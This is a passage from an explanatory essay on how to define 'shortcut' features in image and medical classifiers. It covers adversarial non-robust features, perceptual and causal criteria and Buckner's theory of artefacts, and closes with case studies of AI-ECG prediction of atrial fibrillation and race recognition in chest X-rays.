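where $1/\lambda$ is larger for stronger attacks. With no attack, $1/\lambda$ is zero and the formula gives back $\sigma^2$. In the example, the ordinary classifier gives the first measurement four times as much influence as the second. If $1/\lambda$ is 0.01, the second measurement has about 27 times as much influence as the first. The adversarially trained classifier therefore relies mostly on a measurement that is right 84.1% of the time, at the expense of one that is right 97.7% of the time.

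Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial training as enforcing a *prior*, an assumption the developer adds about which features to use. Engstrom and colleagues say their work is about "human-alignment" and that developers need to make sure models learn "the right features", but they also say that non-robust features are useful. On their account, the argument from similarity expresses a preference about how a classifier should work, and doesn't show that the features people would reject are poor evidence.

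A defender of the visibility test could justify this preference by pointing out that two photographs that look identical almost always show the same animal, so a classifier that labels them differently is wrong about at least one. But the classifier is wrong because the perturbation leaves the animal unchanged, not because people can't see the perturbation. Fog also leaves the animal unchanged, and everyone can see fog. The defense can fail in medicine, where two scans may look identical although one patient is ill and the other is healthy. A classifier that gave both patients the same diagnosis would be wrong about one of them.

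### The argument from accountability

If a hospital denies someone treatment because of a program's reading of a scan, that person should be able to contest the grounds. That is hard if nobody can see what the program responded to. Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation of its answers can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They add that methods designed to produce readable explanations may hide features the model uses.

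*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) supports part of this argument. The researchers trained classifiers to associate a chosen signal with one category. They counted a classifier as reliant on the signal if adding it to an image from another category gave the associated category a probability above 0.85. They then compared these classifiers' explanations with those from normal ones, and ran a blinded study of whether users could detect the reliance. As the title indicates, such explanations may not help when nobody knows which signal to look for. But people can also fail to look for a visible cue, like the metal token in the pneumonia X-rays.

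People can also contest a decision without seeing its grounds directly. Nobody can see the cholesterol in a blood sample, but a patient can ask for a second test, question the laboratory's methods or look up how often the test is wrong. People could challenge a decision based on an invisible feature in the same way if a separate instrument could measure that feature. Being able to see a feature might not be enough if a network combines it with thousands of others in a way nobody understands.

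Accountability is a good reason to restrict some systems, especially where a person has to review each decision. It concerns what institutions owe the people they judge, and it applies no matter how accurately an imperceptible feature predicts. Someone could accept this reason and still regard the feature as sound evidence.

### Whose perception, and which strategy

Both tests need a standard observer, but people differ in what they perceive. Bell and Wang point out that most psychological research draws its participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. They cite a 2010 review by Henrich and colleagues, which reports "substantial differences" in visual perception when researchers repeat key experiments elsewhere. Some colour-blind people cannot tell a ripe tomato from an unripe one by colour, but that doesn't make colour a shortcut for a machine that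 sorts tomatoes.

The visibility test is hard to fix by choosing the observer more carefully. If a feature has to be visible to most people, much of what radiologists see in a scan would count as a shortcut. If it only has to be visible to one trained expert, a feature could stop being a shortcut as soon as someone learned to spot it, even if the images and the classifier stayed the same.

The human-use test also requires knowing how people do the task, which researchers understand only in part. Subramanian and colleagues needed a dedicated experiment to find which band of frequencies people use to recognise objects, and that is a small part of the answer. Bell and Wang note that some researchers also want models to reach their answers the way people do. Neurons and computer chips can't work identically, so the comparison has to be between mental steps, and psychologists have no settled list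 of those. Bell and Wang argue that without such a list, a critic could describe almost any rule as either human-like or spurious.

People can also misjudge which cue another creature is using. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, despite having poor colour vision, but were actually smelling the paint. Once the experimenters controlled for smell, the ability disappeared. Smell was the wrong cue because the experiment was meant to test colour vision, but it would have been a good one if the aim had been to get rats through that maze.

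Instruments that record what people can't perceive raise a further difficulty. Many flowers have ultraviolet markings that bees can see but people can't. A classifier could use these markings to identify a species from pictures taken with a camera that records ultraviolet. Under the visibility test, the markings are a shortcut if the software leaves the ultraviolet values out of the displayed picture but not if it shows them in false colour, even though the flower, the camera and the classifier's accuracy are the same in both cases.

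Finally, many developers want systems that do better than people, as Geirhos and colleagues concede for medical and safety-critical uses. Under either test, a program limited to human features could still outperform a tired doctor by weighing those features more consistently, but it could not use evidence that doctors miss. Bell and Wang add that developers may want a system to work differently from people in order to avoid human bias. Amazon's experimental hiring tool came to favour men after learning from past human decisions. According to Geirhos and colleagues, removing applicants' names did not help, because the tool could infer gender from clues such as the names of women's colleges. A recruiter reading the same applications could also see those clues.

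### Visible, invisible and dependable

Resemblance to people may still be a useful sign that a model is dependable. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) compares 491 vision models with more than 425,000 judgements from about 1,200 people. Models whose internal representations were closer to people's did better when the type of image changed, even after correcting for their accuracy on the original data. But when models had to learn a new category from a few examples, those with high or low alignment both did better than those in between.

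That study compares existing models, which may differ in other ways too. The Decoder's *Human-aligned AI models prove more robust and reliable* describes a *Nature* study in which researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and German institutions changed models to better reflect human visual judgements. The models became more robust and made fewer errors, which is better evidence that alignment helps. However, the report attributes the original problem to how models organise concepts, because they focus on local similarities and miss broader categories. Neither study isolates features that people cannot see.

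This table gives examples of visible features that are not dependable and of dependable features that people cannot see. A feature is dependable if it keeps predicting well in the conditions where people intend to use the system.

| | Dependable | Undependable |
|---|---|---|
| **People can see it** | The shape of a cow | The pasture around a cow |
| **People cannot see it** | Ultraviolet markings on a petal | The pattern a hospital's scanner leaves in its images |

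The visibility test classifies the cow's shape and the scanner pattern correctly, but it wrongly accepts the pasture and rejects the petal markings. The human-use test correctly rejects the pasture, because people would not identify a cow by the grass alone. It still wrongly rejects the petal markings, which belong to the flower and should identify the species wherever it grows.

People on both sides use "shortcut" for something a model should not rely on. A defender who objects that the table assumes its conclusion by using dependability as the standard therefore still has to explain what is wrong with relying on the petal markings. The defender could answer that people can't check the markings, which is the argument from accountability, or that the model is supposed to classify flowers by the features people see, which is true only of some tasks.

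### When human judgement is the task

In some tasks the right answer is whatever people would say. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) uses one such task, judging how glossy a surface looks, to compare vision models with people. Twenty observers had rated 50 computer-generated surfaces from 1 (matte) to 6 (glossy). The researchers calculated a gloss score for each surface from each model's internal representation, then measured how closely the scores followed the observers' average ratings.

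Suppose two of the surfaces have the same finish, but the lighting makes one look glossier. A model that worked out the true finish from a faint pattern in the pixels would fail at this task because it would get the ratings wrong. The same applies to a program that predicts whether drivers will notice a road sign, or whether viewers will mind compression damage in a film. Bell and Wang likewise warn that neglecting human-likeness is riskier where human decisions are the gold standard.

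The argument from labels is strongest here, because the ratings depend on what the observers saw and there is no further fact for an invisible feature to reveal. An invisible feature could still predict the ratings. If the graphics program left a trace too faint to see in brightly lit scenes, and people rated those scenes as glossier, a model could learn to use the trace. Erasing the trace would change the model's predictions but not the observers' ratings.

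## Defining shortcuts by the origin of the correlation

Under a third definition, a useful feature is a shortcut if its correlation with the label has the wrong kind of origin, though it is hard to say which origins are wrong. People can't see the ultraviolet markings on a petal or the trace a scanner leaves in an X-ray, but these features correlate with their labels for different reasons. The plant grows the markings, while the trace correlates with disease only because a hospital sends its sicker patients to one machine.

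### Four origins

| Origin of the correlation | Example | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| The object itself | A petal's ultraviolet markings | A variety of the flower without them |
| A common cause | Moonlight and tides, which both follow the moon's phase | Cloud, or a barrier across the harbour |
| The way people collected the data | A photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of waterbirds | Pictures by anyone else |
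| The model's own processing | Interference between features that share neurons | A network that packs its features differently |

Chance can also produce a correlation. Bell and Wang give the example of a sample in which air pollution seems to follow the phase of the moon, a pattern that disappears in a new sample. In-distribution tests detect most correlations of this kind.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) also sorts correlations by origin. A correlation is *world-induced* if it exists outside the dataset, as when waterbirds spend more time on water than landbirds do. A *sampling-induced* correlation exists only in the dataset, usually because somebody collected or measured the data badly. The paper's example is the photographer's signature. People sometimes create such correlations deliberately, for instance to plant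 a backdoor in a classifier.

But their definition counts a correlation as spurious if the feature is irrelevant to the intended way of doing the task, whatever the correlation's origin. If the task were to classify the birds in the same photographs by habitat, they point out, the background would be relevant and the birds' own features would be spurious.

### Causes, effects and common causes

The standard definition in statistics depends on the correlation's origin, because a correlation is spurious if it isn't causal. According to Bell and Wang, a popular view is that a correlation is causal if changing one quantity also changes the other. The correlation between moonlight and tides isn't causal in this sense, since shining more light on a beach doesn't change the tide. Under this definition, moonlight is a shortcut even where it predicts the tides reliably.

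Taken literally, the definition also excludes almost everything in a medical image. A tumour causes the shadow on an X-ray, so erasing the shadow would not remove the disease. When people label photographs by eye, however, the picture does cause the label. If someone retouched a photograph to remove a cat's ears, a labeller might no longer write "cat", although the animal would be unchanged. Whether ears are a "causal feature" therefore depends on whether the label records the animal's species or the labeller's opinion.

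A better version would count a feature as legitimate if the labelled condition causes it. The tumour's shadow would then qualify, but so would the chest tube from the earlier example, because doctors insert it to treat a collapsed lung. To exclude the tube, the definition would have to cover every step from the disease to the image, including any at which a doctor has already made the diagnosis.

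Steinmann and colleagues discuss a causal chain in which $A$ causes $B$ and $B$ causes $C$. For example, smoking causes a lung disease, which causes a shadow on an X-ray. They write that $C$ does not reliably predict $B$ when somebody intervenes on $B$. That seems wrong, at least in this example. If a treatment clears the disease, the shadow clears too, so it still indicates who is ill. Smoking history predicts the disease less well, because the treatment has broken the link between them. The shadow would become unreliable if somebody altered the shadow itself, for instance by retouching the image.

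Knowing what causes a correlation therefore helps a developer work out which changes would break it. A developer who knows how a hospital assigns patients to scanners can predict that the scanner's trace will fail as a predictor at other hospitals before seeing any of their images. Origin is thus valuable evidence for someone who defines shortcuts by failure, but that doesn't justify rejecting a predictor like moonlight, which tracks the tides without causing them.

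### Neither signal nor noise

In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, the philosopher Buckner (2020) considers the origin of non-robust features. Critics had thought these features were random noise, while defenders thought they were real patterns in the data. The experiments by Ilyas and colleagues are strong evidence that they aren't random noise, since noise wouldn't help a network classify new photographs. Buckner argues that this doesn't show that they are real patterns, because a predictive feature may be an *artefact*.

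An artefact is a systematic, reproducible pattern that arises when an instrument or processing method interacts with the world. It can carry information about its source, but until people know how it arises, they can easily misread it and may draw false conclusions or discard good evidence. Buckner concludes that researchers need a theory of the artefacts that neural networks produce.

One of Buckner's examples is the Doppler shift. Suppose a train passes at 30 metres per second while sounding its horn at 400 hertz. A person beside the track hears about 439 hertz as the train approaches and 368 as it leaves. A naive listener may think the horn itself has changed, but someone who understands the effect can calculate the train's speed from the two pitches. Weather forecasters use Doppler shifts in a similar way. The example shows that a misleading pattern can become good evidence once people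 know its origin. It is a slightly odd example of an artefact, though, because the sound reaching the listener really does change, whatever instrument records it.

The Gibbs overshoot fits the description better, since the processing creates it. A signal that jumps back and forth between −1 and 1 can be approximated by adding up smooth waves:

$$\frac{4}{\pi}\Big(\sin x+\frac{\sin 3x}{3}+\frac{\sin 5x}{5}+\cdots\Big)$$

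With five waves, the sum overshoots beside each jump and peaks at about 1.18 instead of 1. With 125 waves, it still peaks at about 1.18, but 25 times closer to the jump. No finite number of waves removes the overshoot. The overshoot reliably marks where the signal jumps but gives the wrong height there. Buckner suggests that in a heart recording, it might help someone measure the rhythm but could lead to serious mistakes if someone used the voltage to calibrate a pacemaker.

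It is also a mistake to dismiss a feature just because people can't perceive it. Birds have four types of colour receptor, one more than people, and can see strong contrasts in plumage that looks plain to us. Those contrasts may explain why a mating display works, so a biologist who dismissed them as artefacts would miss a real pattern in the feathers.

A longer preprint, Buckner (2020), *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, gives a personal example. When Buckner cycled through one forest in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees reliably caused a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. Buckner had no such auras anywhere else in Germany, so an aura was a perfect sign of being in that forest on a sunny day. But the aura came from Buckner's visual cortex reacting to the light, and nobody would call it a feature of the forest.

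Buckner suggests using interventions to identify artefacts. For example, medicine that prevents the aura changes nothing in the forest. This test has the same weakness as the causal definition, because erasing a tumour's shadow doesn't change the tumour either. Buckner accepts that the requirement may be too strict for some sciences.

The heart recording poses a deeper problem for a definition based on origin, because the overshoot arises in the same way in both uses but helps in one and harms in the other. Buckner acknowledges this. If "artefact" means an undesirable product of processing, whether something is an artefact depends on the purpose. If it means any product of processing, some artefacts are worth using. Under either meaning, the origin alone doesn't determine whether a model should rely on the feature.

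Buckner's practical advice is sounder. He recommends treating predictive but inscrutable features with more suspicion if they are artefacts, until researchers understand them and can correct for them. For example, image generators used to leave faint checkerboard patterns in their pictures. Researchers traced the patterns to the step size of one operation in the network and reduced them by using an alternative operation. But Buckner's classification equates "robust" with understandable to people and "non-robust" with inscrutable. This is too simple, because a cat's whiskers are a non-robust feature that people can easily understand.

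### Green, grue and natural similarity

Buckner connects the dispute to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is *grue* if it is green before some future time $t$ or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two hypotheses imply different colors for emeralds after $t$. Goodman asked what justifies choosing "emeralds are green."

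Goodman argued that "grue" can't be rejected just because its definition mentions a time. He introduced a companion word, *bleen*, for things that are blue before $t$ or green after it. People who had grown up with these words could define "green" as "grue before $t$ and bleen afterwards", which also mentions a time. Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in their habits of classification, possibly by historical accident.

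A classifier's training data are like the emeralds before $t$. The pictures of stars and moons, for example, fitted shape and position equally well.

W. V. Quine replied to Goodman that people prefer green because evolution shaped them to notice similarities that helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. This gives people some reason to trust the features that seem natural to them. An adversarial perturbation changes a network's answer but not a person's, so the features it exploits are not natural in Quine's sense.

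Quine expected mature sciences to gradually abandon people's innate sense of similarity and keep whatever worked best. Zoologists, for instance, class whales with mammals although whales look more like fish. Buckner points out that Quine did not show unnatural features to be unsuitable for science, and argues that even Quine would probably accept a network's features if they allowed better prediction and control.

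Buckner's main example is protein folding. In its first folding competition, the AlphaFold system beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Buckner speculates that such systems may depend on "interaction fingerprints", complex patterns that are spread along the whole protein chain and that people can't grasp. Explanations based on these patterns might never give people a feeling of understanding. But Buckner notes that other virtues of explanations, such as precision, factual accuracy and fit with background theory, could make up for some of that loss.

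In a later paper on comparing human and machine intelligence, Buckner (2021) goes further, arguing that networks' answers to adversarial examples may be correct. On this view, it is hard to justify excluding the features behind those answers from science without assuming that human perception sets the standard.

This is a good reply to anyone who rejects a feature just because people find it unnatural, but it gives much less reason to trust any particular feature. Evolution tested human categories over many generations and in many environments, while training may have tested a network's feature on only one dataset. Quine's argument therefore still gives some support to visible features in everyday photographs, but less in protein science or radiology, where human perception never had to work with the relevant patterns.

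### Containments and ensembles

Some non-robust features may be mixtures of simpler ones. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for non-robust features in linear classifiers, which multiply each pixel value by a weight and add up the results. For a linear feature, the correlation under attack equals the ordinary correlation minus the amount an attacker can shift the feature's value.

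Goh plotted a set of basic features for telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. The high-frequency features were less useful and less robust than the others, and none of the features seemed to be useful but non-robust. Goh then showed two ways to construct useful, non-robust features.

A *containment* mixes a useful robust feature $f_R$ with a useless fragile one $f_N$:

$$f=\frac{\alpha f_R+(1-\alpha)f_N}{c}$$

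Here $\alpha$ is the share of the robust feature and $c$ rescales the result to the common scale. Suppose $f_R$ has a correlation of 0.8 with the label and an attacker can move it by 0.1. Suppose $f_N$ has no correlation with the label or with $f_R$, and the attacker can move it by 4. With $\alpha=0.8$, the mixture has a correlation of 0.78 with the label, which falls to −0.29 if the attacker moves both parts. The mixture therefore meets the definition of a useful non-robust feature, although all of its correlation with the label comes from the robust part.

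An *ensemble* combines many features that are fragile and almost useless individually:

$$f=\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \operatorname{sign}\big(\mathbb{E}[y\cdot f_i(x)]\big)\,f_i$$

The sign flips features where necessary so that they all point towards the same class. The sum of 150,528 faint clues described earlier is an ensemble. Each clue had a correlation of only 0.01 with the class, but their sum has a correlation of 0.97. The small shift described in that example changes the sum's correlation to −0.97.

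Buckner would discard containments, because the robust part alone is more reliable and predicts at least as well. In the example, the robust part's correlation is 0.8, compared with 0.78 for the containment. Buckner compares containments to grue, since both look arbitrarily pieced together. Buckner thinks ensembles may be worth keeping, but describes the finished ensemble as robust, while in Goh's construction it is non-robust. Anyone who keeps an ensemble for its information has to accept that an attacker can reverse it.

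Non-robust features may just be containments, ordinary visible features with some useless sensitivity attached. Engstrom and colleagues agree that their definition allows this but reply that the fixed-target experiment rules it out as an explanation of their results. In that experiment, each perturbed photograph carries the label of the next class. If the features were containments, the perturbation would flip only the useless part. A new network trained on these photographs would then learn to link the robust part with the false label and do badly on ordinary photographs, but the network in the experiment did not do badly.

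The reply is convincing, and Goh had already noted that the experiments can distinguish the two constructions. But the reply doesn't show that networks never learn containments, or where the clues in an ensemble come from. An ensemble could consist of thousands of faint traces left by a camera or thousands of faint differences in fur, and either would pass the fixed-target test if it predicted the labels of the test photographs.

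### Tracing the origin of an invisible feature

People can usually guess why a visible feature accompanies a label. For example, cows eat grass, so photographs of cows tend to show pasture. The origin of a pattern that looks like noise is much harder to guess, and researchers have proposed several explanations. Springer and colleagues suggest that such patterns come from small parts of visible features, while Gorton and Lewis suggest interference inside the network. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, traces some perturbations to flaws in a single classifier.

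Whether the word "shortcut" applies depends on which explanation is right. If a network learns to suppress small amounts of interference, as Gorton and Lewis describe, the interference matters only when an attacker overwhelms this protection. A sensitivity that appears only under attack doesn't help the network predict ordinary labels, so it is a defect rather than a useful feature, and it can't be a shortcut. An artefact like Buckner's aura could be a shortcut, because it predicts something under ordinary conditions.

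A feature can also have more than one origin, so there may be no simple answer to whether it comes from the data or the model. As Engstrom and colleagues point out, a predictive pattern might exist in the photographs even though only certain network designs can learn it. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports experiments in which interference arose inside the network, but correlations in the data shaped the pattern of interference.

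Existing datasets seldom show where a correlation comes from, because they record what happened but not what would have happened under other conditions. Bell and Wang report that some researchers think it is possible in principle to infer causes from such data, while others consider it nearly hopeless. A new experiment is more informative. If a hospital scans the same patients on two machines and a pattern changes with the machine, the pattern depends on the equipment. If the pattern stays the same, the difference between the machines is not its source, although both machines might add the same trace.

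### Agreement between models

Buckner proposes another test, *triangulation*, borrowed from sociology. Because no method is perfectly reliable, sociologists study a question with several and put more trust in an answer that all of them support. Researchers could likewise train many kinds of model on the same data. A feature that keeps appearing is less likely to be an artefact of one model. Buckner adds that researchers don't yet know which aspects of a model produce which features, so they don't know what to vary.

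Li and colleagues' comparison of learning methods serves as a triangulation test, although they didn't present it as one. Attacks transferred well between network designs but poorly between learning methods, so varying only the design would have made the features look much more general than they were.

Robust features were useful under every learning method in the comparison, but, unexpectedly, training on them didn't reliably make a network robust. Under a strong attack, a network trained with labels on the robust images classified only 3.5% of pictures correctly, and a contrastive network classified 0.2%.

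Failing the test is weak evidence that a feature is an artefact, because some learning methods miss faint patterns, whether genuine or not. Similarly, bacteria are visible under a microscope but not to the naked eye, and this difference is no reason to doubt that they exist.

Passing the test can also mislead, because models trained on the same data can all learn its artefacts. Suppose 90% of networks would learn a genuine sign of disease, 90% would learn a trace left by the scanner, and 10% would develop a certain processing quirk. If the networks vary independently and five out of five respond to an unknown feature, the odds that the feature is a genuine sign rather than a quirk rise by a factor of $9^5$, or about 59,000. (Real networks trained on similar data tend to share some quirks, so the true factor would be smaller.) The odds that it is a genuine sign rather than a scanner's trace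 stay the same, however many networks are tested.

Triangulation would be more informative if researchers varied the source of the data as well as the model. They could collect images with different instruments, at different sites and under different rules for selecting cases, then check whether the same feature still predicts the label. A trace that depends on one scanner or one hospital's way of assigning patients would probably stop predicting it. A cue like the chest tube might still predict the label in every dataset. Researchers would need a separate test on untreated patients to expose it, and they are unlikely to think of one if they can't see what the model is using.

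## Medical signals that doctors cannot see

The three definitions are harder to apply to medicine than to photographs of cows, because many medical labels don't come from someone looking at the image. Doctors would like to use signs of a heart disorder in recordings that look normal, for example, but hardly anyone wants a diagnostic program to use traces of a patient's race in an X-ray.

### A rhythm disorder in a normal heartbeat

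Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm associated with a nearly fivefold risk of stroke. It often comes and goes without symptoms. An electrocardiogram (ECG) usually records the heart's electrical activity for only ten seconds, so it can look normal in someone who has the disorder. As many as 30% of patients remain undiagnosed until complications appear, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Electrocardiograms Recorded in Sinus Rhythm*, a review of 19 studies (Mrak, Naji and Dinevski, 2026).

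Attia, Noseworthy and colleagues (2019), in *An artificial intelligence-enabled ECG algorithm for the identification of patients*, trained a network to identify patients with atrial fibrillation from normal-looking ECG recordings. They used 649,931 recordings of 180,922 patients at the Mayo Clinic in the United States. A patient counted as having the disorder if another recording showed atrial fibrillation or the related atrial flutter. The comparison patients had no such recording and no diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in their files. The labels therefore didn't depend on what anyone could see in the recordings the network received.

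On 36,280 patients set aside for testing, the network had an AUC of 0.87, where guessing would give 0.5. At the chosen cut-off it flagged 79.0% of patients with the disorder and cleared 79.5% of the others. Only 8.4% of the test patients had the disorder, so the share of flagged patients who had it was

$$\frac{0.790\times0.084}{0.790\times0.084+0.205\times0.916}\approx 26\%$$

Some of the other 74% may have had atrial fibrillation that nobody had caught, as Attia and colleagues point out.

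They suspect that the network responds to scarring and enlargement of the atria, the heart's upper chambers. These changes can precede the disorder and slightly alter the P wave, the small bump that the atria produce on an ECG. Anyone can see the P wave, but no single measurement of it had predicted the disorder well enough to be useful. The network may be combining many faint signs. Mrak and colleagues describe a later study that used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted the end of the P wave, when the left atrium activates. This fits the proposed explanation, although the maps don't show which property of that region the network uses.

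The timing of the recordings means that the network could have detected signs of treatment rather than the disorder itself. More than half of the test recordings from patients with the disorder were made within a week of the first recording that showed it, and some were made afterwards. When Attia and colleagues used only recordings made after the disorder had appeared, the AUC rose to 0.90. Suzuki, Motogi and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying patients with atrial fibrillation during sinus rhythm on ECG*, also got their best results when they included later recordings. The atria may have changed further by then, but the patients may also have started treatment. Attia and colleagues mention that networks can detect levels of heart-rhythm drugs from an ECG. Like the chest tube in the X-rays of collapsed lungs, signs of treatment would not help doctors find undiagnosed patients. Neither study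 shows that treatment affected its results.

### Other hospitals and people of the same age

The result holds up well at other hospitals. According to Mrak and colleagues, the Mayo Clinic's network also had an AUC of 0.87 in Belgium, and another research group's network scored between 0.83 and 0.93 in several external tests. They rate the risk of bias as high in eight of the 19 studies and low in only four, so the exact figures may be somewhat inaccurate.

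A change of patients can matter more than a change of hospital. In a study by Hygrell and colleagues that the review covers, a network scored 0.80 in a group of mixed ages but only 0.62 in groups of people of similar age. Age probably explains much of this difference. Suppose that patients with atrial fibrillation are on average 12 years older than the others, and that ages in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 years. A program that could read only a patient's age from the ECG would have an AUC of

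$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{12}{12\sqrt{2}}\right)\approx 0.76$$

Among people who are all 75, it would score 0.5. Age is a real risk factor, but the doctor already knows it.

Comparisons with ordinary clinical information are therefore more useful than the headline accuracy. In one long follow-up in the review, a network's score predicted new cases with an AUC of 0.69, about as well as a standard clinical risk score, and combining the two gave 0.72. Another study found a larger gain, from 0.83 for the network alone to 0.89 for the combination. *AI-ECG Risk Stratification for Atrial Fibrillation* divided patients into four risk bands, and only one was still associated with the disorder after adjustment for the usual risk factors. The recordings probably contain some information that doctors don't already have, but less than an AUC of 0.87 suggests.

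### Whether acting on the prediction helps patients

The most informative follow-up is *Artificial intelligence-guided screening for atrial fibrillation using electrocardiogram during sinus rhythm* (2022). It recruited 1,003 people with risk factors for stroke but no known atrial fibrillation, and gave each a heart monitor to wear for up to 30 days. The monitors found the disorder in 48 of the 633 people the network had rated high-risk (7.6%) and in 6 of the 370 it had rated low-risk (1.6%). Since nobody had a prior diagnosis, traces of treatment for atrial fibrillation can't easily explain the difference.

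The study also compared participants with similar patients who received usual care. Over about ten months, doctors diagnosed the disorder in 10.6% of the high-risk participants and 3.6% of their counterparts. But the study did not assign people at random, and monitoring finds more cases in almost any group. Low-risk participants were also diagnosed more often than their counterparts (2.4% versus 0.9%), although that difference could be due to chance. A smaller Japanese study, *AI‐ECG for early detection of atrial fibrillation*, found only 11 new cases among 362 people. After excluding people whose recordings did not show a normal rhythm, its estimate was too imprecise to show whether the risk groups differed.

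Finding more cases of atrial fibrillation is useful only if treating them prevents strokes. Anticoagulants, which make blood less likely to clot, help patients with confirmed atrial fibrillation but also cause bleeding. Attia and colleagues note that giving them to everyone who has had an unexplained stroke has shown no benefit. A positive prediction therefore justifies monitoring someone but does not yet justify prescribing anticoagulants.

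Trials of monitoring without AI suggest that extra diagnoses don't quickly turn into fewer strokes. The GUARD-AF trial, described in *Effect of Screening for Undiagnosed Atrial Fibrillation on Stroke Prevention*, randomly assigned people aged 70 or over to a 14-day monitoring patch or usual care. NEJM Clinician reports that among nearly 12,000 patients, doctors found atrial fibrillation in 5.0% of the screened group and 3.3% of the usual-care group, but that screening has not yet been shown to reduce strokes. The American College of Cardiology's *AMALFI* (2025) describes a British trial with 5,040 participants, in which a similar patch modestly increased diagnoses and anticoagulant use. A network could improve on these results by choosing whom to monitor.

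A randomised trial in Taiwan, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled ECGs for Atrial Fibrillation Identification and Enhanced Oral Anticoagulant Adoption* (2025), tested a more ordinary use of AI, a program that alerted doctors when the ECG itself showed atrial fibrillation. Anticoagulant prescriptions rose from 12.0% to 23.3%, but strokes and deaths did not differ significantly. The program found atrial fibrillation in only about 500 patients, too few to detect a modest effect on either outcome.

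Mrak and colleagues, whose search ran to November 2025, found that evidence on strokes and deaths was still lacking for predictions made from normal heart rhythms. At least two randomised trials are meant to provide more evidence. Clinical Trials Finder's *Leveraging AI-ECG Technology for Early Notification and Tracking of AF Development* lists as recruiting a Taiwanese trial with 14,726 participants, which tests whether alerts help doctors choose whom to monitor. A second trial, in stroke patients, has further strokes among its main outcomes, according to a registry record reproduced by Syfrah (2026).

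### Recorded race in X-rays

Radiologists generally believe that they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to do so, using the race that patients had reported, which they treat as a social rather than biological category. They mainly used hundreds of thousands of chest X-rays from Boston, Stanford and Emory University in Atlanta, and they limited the task to Asian, Black and White patients. The table gives AUCs for the networks that received chest X-rays and for programs that received only other information about the same patients.

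| Information available to the program | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| X-rays from the dataset used in training | 0.94–0.99 |
| X-rays from a dataset not used in training | 0.96–0.98 |
| X-rays with the brightness of bone removed | 0.94–0.96 |
| X-rays with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred X-rays | 0.64–0.72 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and build, without an image | 0.64–0.65 |
| Diagnoses alone | 0.57–0.61 |
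| Body-mass index alone | 0.52–0.55 |

The signal was spread across the image and across its spatial frequencies. Networks could usually predict race nearly as well from a ninth of the image as from the whole. Race also remained predictable after strong filtering removed either the high or the low frequencies. With the low frequencies removed, networks still did well on images that the radiologists on the team could no longer recognise as X-rays. Accuracy stayed above chance even when the researchers shrank the images to four pixels by four, where fine texture can't explain the result.

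Gichoya and colleagues conclude that none of the bodily characteristics or diagnoses they checked explains the result. One control gives some reason to doubt this, because a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases scored only 0.75. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, which could account for part of the drop. But differences in disease may matter more than the results for diagnoses alone suggest.

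They also argue that the networks don't depend on local differences in how hospitals take images, because accuracy held up across hospitals and within single machines. This does not rule out habits that many hospitals share. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, report that a 2024 study by William Lotter found that technical settings, such as the position from which the X-ray is taken, were major contributors to race recognition. According to the title of Lotter's paper, mitigating these factors also reduces underdiagnosis bias. If staff use one position more often for patients of one group, a network could learn that pattern on a single machine and find it again at other hospitals. Radiologists can see the position but would have missed its link with race.

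Other work also provides evidence against an anatomical explanation. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) reduced each image to a count of how often each shade of grey occurs. According to Sutariya and Petersen, those counts were enough to identify race. In heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted age and sex accurately at different institutions but did worse on race, and that their predictions of race seemed to depend on known differences between the patient groups. The ability to identify race therefore varies between kinds of image, and its source in chest X-rays is only partly known.

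### Encoding, use and harm

If a network can be built to recognise race from an image, the image contains that information, but the answers of a network built to diagnose disease may not depend on it. A model *encodes* an attribute if a program can recover the attribute from the model's internal numbers. It *uses* the attribute if changing only that information would change its answers. The use does *harm* if it leaves some patients worse off, for instance because the model misses more of their illnesses.

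The difference between encoding and use is easy to see in a network's last step. Let $h(x)$ be the list of numbers that the network computes from an image, and let $w\cdot h(x)$ be its score for a disease. The network encodes race if some direction $u$ (of length 1) makes $u\cdot h(x)$ a good guide to race. Deleting that direction changes the disease score by

$$(w\cdot u)\,\big(u\cdot h(x)\big)$$

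If $w$ and $u$ are at right angles, $w\cdot u$ is zero and the score stays the same, however accurately $u\cdot h(x)$ indicates race. (Race may also occupy other directions, so a zero here doesn't prove that the network makes no use of it.)

Finding that a network encodes race is weak evidence that it uses race as a shortcut. Sutariya and Petersen describe work by Ben Glocker and colleagues, who found about as much racial encoding in networks trained to diagnose disease as in a network trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The ImageNet network had never learned about chest disease, so it can't have picked up race as a shortcut for it. Sutariya and Petersen infer that the diagnostic networks had learned racial shortcuts only to a minor degree, if at all.

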